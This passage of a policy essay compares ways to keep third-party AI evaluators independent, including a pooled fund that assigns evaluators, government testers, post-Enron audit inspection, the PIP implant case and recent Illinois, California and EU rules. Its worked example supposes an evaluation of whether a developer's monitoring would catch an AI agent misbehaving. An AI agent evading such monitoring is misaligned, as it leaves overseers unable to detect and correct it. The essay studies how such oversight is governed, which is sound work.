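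Both objections are reasonable, but the Gujarat reform partly answers the one about quality. Its auditors had guaranteed fees and still became more accurate, because someone checked their readings and later paid them for accuracy. Ratings are harder to check, since years may pass before anyone knows whether a bond will default. Politics also mattered, because everyone involved in Gujarat agreed that the audits were failing, while the large rating agencies had a profitable business to defend. AI developers have said they want credible evaluators but have not offered to give up choosing them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028, but the developers will hire the auditors.

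### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues have published a detailed plan under which developers would pay into a compulsory fund and an allocation committee would choose the evaluators. The committee's members would serve fixed terms, declare their conflicts of interest and withdraw from cases that affected them. Developers and evaluators could advise on what an assessment should involve but could not vote on who would do it.

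Suppose that the law requires an assessment of a developer's new AI agent, and that the question is whether the company's monitoring would catch the agent misbehaving. Under this plan, the assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer pays its fee in advance to a fund administrator. The fee depends on the expected work, such as how complex the assessment is and how much access it needs.
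2. Qualified evaluators bid for the work. Each submits a plan that names the version of the agent, the methods it will use and the evidence it will need.
3. The committee rejects bids that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the costs of the rest. If several evaluators are suitable, it can rotate the work among them. The developer can object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
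4. The chosen evaluator asks for six months of monitoring records, and the developer offers a small sample instead. An independent arbitrator decides whether the sample is enough. If the evaluator never gets evidence it needs, it reports which questions it could not answer.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages, for collecting the data, handing over the evidence and submitting the final assessment. A favourable finding earns no extra money, and neither does a long list of failures.
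6. The developer responds to the findings and fixes what it can, and the evaluator tests the fixes. If the developer disputes a finding, the administrator can pay a second evaluator from a protected reserve to review it.
7. The developer and the public authority that approves evaluators receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the assessment covered, its overall result and its limitations.

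This would remove most of the opportunity for shopping, because the developer could neither choose an evaluator nor hide a bad result by trying another. It would also weaken the motive for catering, because the developer would have no future contracts to offer. The reserve could pay for back-checks too, since Kalkar and colleagues want it to cover repeats of earlier work. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto these checks.

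The final step is the weakest, because a short public statement could give readers less information than METR's current reviews do. In Gujarat, the national auditor complained that the public could not see the audit reports. The fund could instead require the detailed public reports that Charnock and colleagues want from embedded evaluators.

Under competitive bidding, evaluators would need to please the committee instead of developers, and might avoid methods or conclusions that its members disliked. A random draw among all the bidders who met the standard would reduce this pressure, but would sometimes pass over the best bidder.

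Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, Garcia and Siegel Singh (2026) proposed a clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues quote their warning that evaluators who want repeat business have reason to show a developer in a "favorable light rather than the most accurate" one. How far a clearinghouse would prevent this depends on its powers. If it only kept a list of approved evaluators and passed on the fees, developers could still pick the most lenient one. The Gujarat results suggest that it would have to assign the evaluator, set the fee and have someone check the work.

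### Government bodies as assessors

A government could also do the testing itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to determine which AI assessments public bodies should conduct. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the information is sensitive, the risks are severe and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle security and governance audits, as well as tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for the public share of the work.

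Brundage and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or adapt quickly enough. Public salary limits also make it harder for a government institute to compete with developers for researchers.

Another part of the Gujarat study gives reason for caution about official inspectors. The researchers hired recently retired pollution board staff to visit some plants more often, which raised inspections from about two a year to four. A preliminary analysis in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, found that the inspectors reported more violations but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers attribute this to there being too many steps between an inspection and a penalty. A government tester that finds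 a dangerous model will have the same problem unless someone can act on the finding.

Political pressure is the greater danger. A government's armed forces may depend on the models it is testing, for example, and new ministers can redirect a testing body. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it new priorities. A government that uses outside auditors can also keep the power to overrule them. Under India's environmental rules, an official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's.

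A government body is most useful for what private evaluators can't do, such as handling classified information or compelling a company to open its records. The British institute can't compel companies, so Anthropic was able to decline its review. It is safer to have both government and private evaluators run the tests that either can perform, because a minister would then have to silence two assessors to hide a bad result.

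### Scarce experts, continuity and secrets

The usual objection to assigning evaluators is that too few people can do the work. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and a standard way to measure each pollutant, so it mattered little which firm a plant got. AI assessment lacks both the firms and the standard measurements. Suppose that eight organisations are competent to judge a developer's monitoring. If three have financial or personal ties to the company and two others have just worked for its rivals, a random draw has only three possible results. Even so, the developer couldn't choose the most lenient of the three, or replace one that criticised it.

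Better pay may increase the number of evaluators. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid well. But those auditors were already trained, and training AI evaluators takes years. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training, shared methods and new entrants. In the meantime, an assignment system could start with tests that many groups can already run, and add harder ones later.

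Assignment could also reduce the continuity that Charnock and colleagues want, because a new evaluator for every assessment would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. For AI, the committee might assign an evaluator for a fixed three-year term that the developer could neither shorten nor renew. The evaluator could then use what it learned without hoping for an extension, although three years is also long enough for its staff to become friends with the developer's.

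Developers will object that they can't trust strangers with their secrets. To reduce that risk, the plan of Kalkar and colleagues would have the authority that approves evaluators check their security before they enter the draw. Sensitive records could stay in a controlled environment where evaluators could read but not copy them, and an evaluator that leaked could lose its approval and face legal action. Rotation would still let more outsiders see each company's methods over time, which is another reason for long terms.

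### Capture of the fund

A fund that chooses every evaluator would be a target for capture, because a developer that influenced the fund would not need to influence individual assessors. The risk exists even if no developer has a vote, because most people who understand frontier AI well enough to sit on the committee have worked for developers, taken money from the same donors as the evaluators, or hope to do one of these later. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the fund's budget and that independent accountants audit it every year. These checks should catch misspent money, but not a committee that honestly shares the developers' view of which risks matter.

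Politicians could also use the budget to punish the fund after an embarrassing report. Setting the fee formula in law for several years at a time would make this harder. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September include most of the likely payers. If they jointly threatened to slow investment, a government might still weaken the fund.

Gujarat's software suggests that the simplest protection is to leave people as little to decide as possible. The committee could publish the requirements for each assessment and the list of evaluators that met them, then draw a name from the list in public. A biased committee could still write the requirements to suit a favourite, but outsiders could see the requirements and which evaluators had failed them.

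## Licensing, inspecting and penalising assessors

Most laws on AI assessment leave developers free to choose and pay their own assessors. Lawmakers can still make leniency risky for assessors by licensing them, inspecting their files and punishing those who approve what they should have failed. The United States has regulated company auditors this way since 2002, and researchers have studied the results closely.

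### Company audits after Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, hid its debts for years and went bankrupt in 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a quarrel over the accounts could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies hire their own auditors, but on new conditions:

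- An auditor may not sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping, valuations or the design of its financial computer systems.
- A committee of independent board members hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the managers whose accounts are under review no longer do.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

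The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Every year the Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, usually risky ones, and read the working papers, which investors don't see, to check whether the evidence the auditor had supported the opinion. The Board can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

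### Whether inspection and rotation worked

For years some governments, including China's, did not let the Board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the Board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but American evidence also suggests that inspection improves audits. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions to clients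 whose accounts contained errors.

Inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 46% of the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick audits that are more likely to have problems.

Inspectors can also be captured. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the Board and obtained confidential lists of audits inspectors planned to review. Its staff then revised the files for some of those audits to improve them. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. AI evaluation would face the same danger, because an inspector's staff would probably come from the few organisations it inspected.

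The evidence for rotating partners is weaker. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that Chinese auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the Board's data on American audits and found little benefit from bringing in a new partner. Audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, so a new one had little to put right. A new partner also works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. Replacing METR's six employees at Anthropic every few years might prevent friendships from forming, but METR would depend on Anthropic for access as much as before.

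Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its job would in some ways be easier than the Board's, because METR has published so few reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that an inspector could read the private file behind every one, including the redacted evidence. But the Board judges audits against detailed standards, and AI evaluators have few such standards. Desai, who also wants independent quality reviews of assessors, points out that people who understand AI models and people who understand audits each lack part of the necessary expertise.

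### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

A licensed assessor can follow its rules and still miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system since the late 1990s. It was a notified body, a private firm that a national authority approves to certify products for sale across the European Union. Manufacturers choose and pay their own notified bodies.

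TÜV Rheinland checked the design documents and the procedures PIP said it followed. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced each visit, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

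TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the law required. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported its position in 2017, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a product might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Nobody has shown that the company wanted to be lenient. Its checks could catch a manufacturer's honest mistakes but not deliberate deception, and METR described its own early reviews of Anthropic in the same way.

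The EU rewrote the rules in 2017, and the new ones took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Generally, nobody may lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. Officials from other countries help check the notified bodies. A manufacturer still chooses its notified body, but it may not apply to two at once, and it must disclose any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew.

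The disclosure rule is the part most worth copying for AI, because it lets readers discount a pass that came only after several failures. An AI law could require developers to list every assessment they commissioned, including those they ended early.

The stricter regime also left too few approved notified bodies to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 so that hospitals would not run short of them.

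### AEF-1 and the September letter

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and disclosure. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

Besides the conditions on ownership, pay and access, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September says that developers should admit several evaluators with different outlooks and encourage them to say where they disagree. It also says that evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without managers filtering the message. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy. The letter also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

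An evaluator using AEF-1 fills in a checklist for each evaluation, so readers can see which conditions it met that time. This is an advantage over the Declaration of Principles, the election observers' voluntary code, which an observer group endorses once for all its missions, good and bad. However, Bak-Coleman showed that the AEF-1 checklist misses some conflicts of interest.

The main weakness of both codes is that nobody enforces them. Each evaluator decides whether a developer's terms are good enough. The head of Transluce signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that keep all results on internal models out of its public report. Transluce published those terms, which is more than many observer groups do, and it may have been right to think limited access better than none. But if each evaluator makes that choice alone, a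 developer can offer less than the minimum and still find one that accepts. The letter says that such conditions should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

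The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's main safety duties, which include following the developer's own safety framework. The developer sets the thresholds in that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass an honest audit.

Nobody licenses the auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", but in practice the developer decides who has it. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether the term covers Accenture's business of helping clients adopt AI.

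The Act gives auditors stronger access rights than the contracts of autumn 2026. The auditor has a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can make it read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. The state is entitled only to the redacted copy, so its officials can't routinely check whether the cuts removed something important.

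The Act also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but it does not extend this protection to reports made to the auditor. Employees who remember OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers may therefore be reluctant to talk to an auditor.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Hiring a lenient auditor still meets the requirement, and the Act sets no penalty for the auditor.

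### California's designation and registry

California passed two laws that regulate assessors, although it doesn't require any developer to use one. Governor Gavin Newsom approved both laws on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates an official category of independent verification organisation (IVO). By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an applicant has to show to gain the title and when it can lose it. The grounds for losing it that the agency must consider include misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's objectivity. The agency could therefore punish leniency if it can detect it, but GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require it to inspect the IVOs' work. Each IVO reports once a year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include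 engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject but have an interest in how strict the criteria are.

AB 1405 is broader, requiring anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to register with the same agency from 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not review their own work. Nobody may seek a job with a company while working on its audit, and nobody may audit work for which they had significant responsibility at that company within the past 12 months. Audit reports must list what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access.

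These rules deal with most of the conflicts that Bak-Coleman found, including the METR worker who was in job talks with Anthropic. But METR's October assessment was about how fast AI was accelerating research, not about compliance with state law, so the registry's rules would probably not have applied to it. Legislators also weakened the bill by removing an earlier version's ban on auditors taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final version lets auditors start looking for a job there the day they finish.

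Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency can refer an offender to the attorney general. It can also remove the offender from the registry, but only after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

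### Connecticut, Congress and the European code

Connecticut is trying a voluntary pilot. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five organisations to verify AI systems against standards set by the state, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

Two federal proposals would go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, license the organisations that audit frontier models twice a year, and would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft that Anthropic has floated to Congress. Under that draft, the government would act only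 if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an evaluator's warning about anything less would have no legal effect.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need one if it has searched, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that offered unattractive terms might find it fairly easy to qualify for the second exception.

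| | Who approves assessors | Who selects them | What independence means | What a lenient assessor faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | No financial interest on either side; pay does not depend on the result | Nothing in the Act |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The company, if it wants an assessment | No dependence on the company's management or operations; market-rate pay that does not depend on the result | Possible loss of its designation |
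| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register | The company | No compromising interests, review of one's own work or job talks during the audit | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Nobody; the developer applies the code's criteria | The developer | Evaluators must be external and independent | Nothing in the code |

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a developer that refuses them access. The American state laws include no such power. A developer that expected such an evaluation might worry more about an over-generous first assessment, because experts it had not chosen could repeat the work.

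### Legal protection for companies that pass

Some lawmakers want to reward companies that submit to an assessment with protection in court. An earlier version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when it injured someone, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). At that time, the bill would also have let the certifying organisations audit their own independence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

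An example with invented numbers shows how this could have encouraged shopping. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing. If a pass is worth $2 million in customers' goodwill, an attempt brings in $0.4 million on average, so the developer of an unsafe model won't try. Now suppose the developer also has a 1% chance of facing a $2 billion claim, and certification cuts its chance of losing in court from 60% to 30%. That protection adds $6 million (1% × 30% × $2 billion) to the value of a pass. An attempt then brings in $1.6 million on average, so it pays to try, and to try again after each failure.

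The final version of SB 813 is much more cautious. An audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. In Illinois, a developer that has made a false statement about its safety has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith. A favourable audit would probably help it show that it did.

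There is a good argument for giving assessed developers some legal protection, because they have little reason to volunteer for an assessment that can only hurt them. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. It advises developers to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to their audits. Developers have two reasons to want a lenient auditor if a candid report can be used against them and a clean one gives them legal protection. A law could reduce this problem by protecting only companies that disclose every attempted assessment, or only those whose assessor was paid from a pooled fund they did not control.

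### Liability for assessors

Penalties for assessors work in the opposite direction. The earlier condition for strictness to pay compared *q*, the chance that someone exposes a lenient assessor, with its number of clients, *k*, and the fraction of other clients, *f*, who leave after a strict verdict. A penalty worth *L* clients for exposed leniency changes the condition to:

*q* > (1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)) / (*k* + *L*)

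Suppose a lenient evaluator with six clients has a 10% chance of being exposed. If an inspector also examines a third of all assessments and detects leniency 80% of the time, that chance rises to 34%.

| | Penalty needed if only the failed client leaves | Penalty needed if half the others leave too |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection (*q* = 10%) | 4 clients | 29 clients |
| Inspection (*q* = 34%) | None | About 4 clients |

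A penalty might have to be large enough to bankrupt the evaluator unless inspection makes a moderate one sufficient. Illinois has neither inspections nor penalties for its auditors. The federal discussion draft would reduce *L* by making licensed organisations immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity would probably have protected an assessor like TÜV Rheinland, which was careless but had not set out to deceive anyone. The draft's licensing body could still punish carelessness by withdrawing a licence, but the people harmed would get no compensation from the assessor.

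The case for immunity is that few organisations would assess frontier models without it. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay damages for a billion-dollar catastrophe, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Large consulting firms could bear the risk more easily, but they are also the most likely to have other business with developers. Unlimited liability might therefore leave assessment to less independent organisations. It would also deter a small evaluator little more than a moderate penalty would, since the evaluator cannot lose more than its assets.

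Losing assessors isn't always harmful. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were generally worse than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing than the old ones to warn that a company might fail. But the United States could lose hundreds of audit firms and still have enough, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer from the inside.

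Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers and auditors who act in good faith get legal protection only if they follow established best practices. A court would then need to know what those practices are. For example, an evaluator that relied on a developer's summaries without asking for the underlying records could lose its protection once a recognised standard required evaluators to ask for them.
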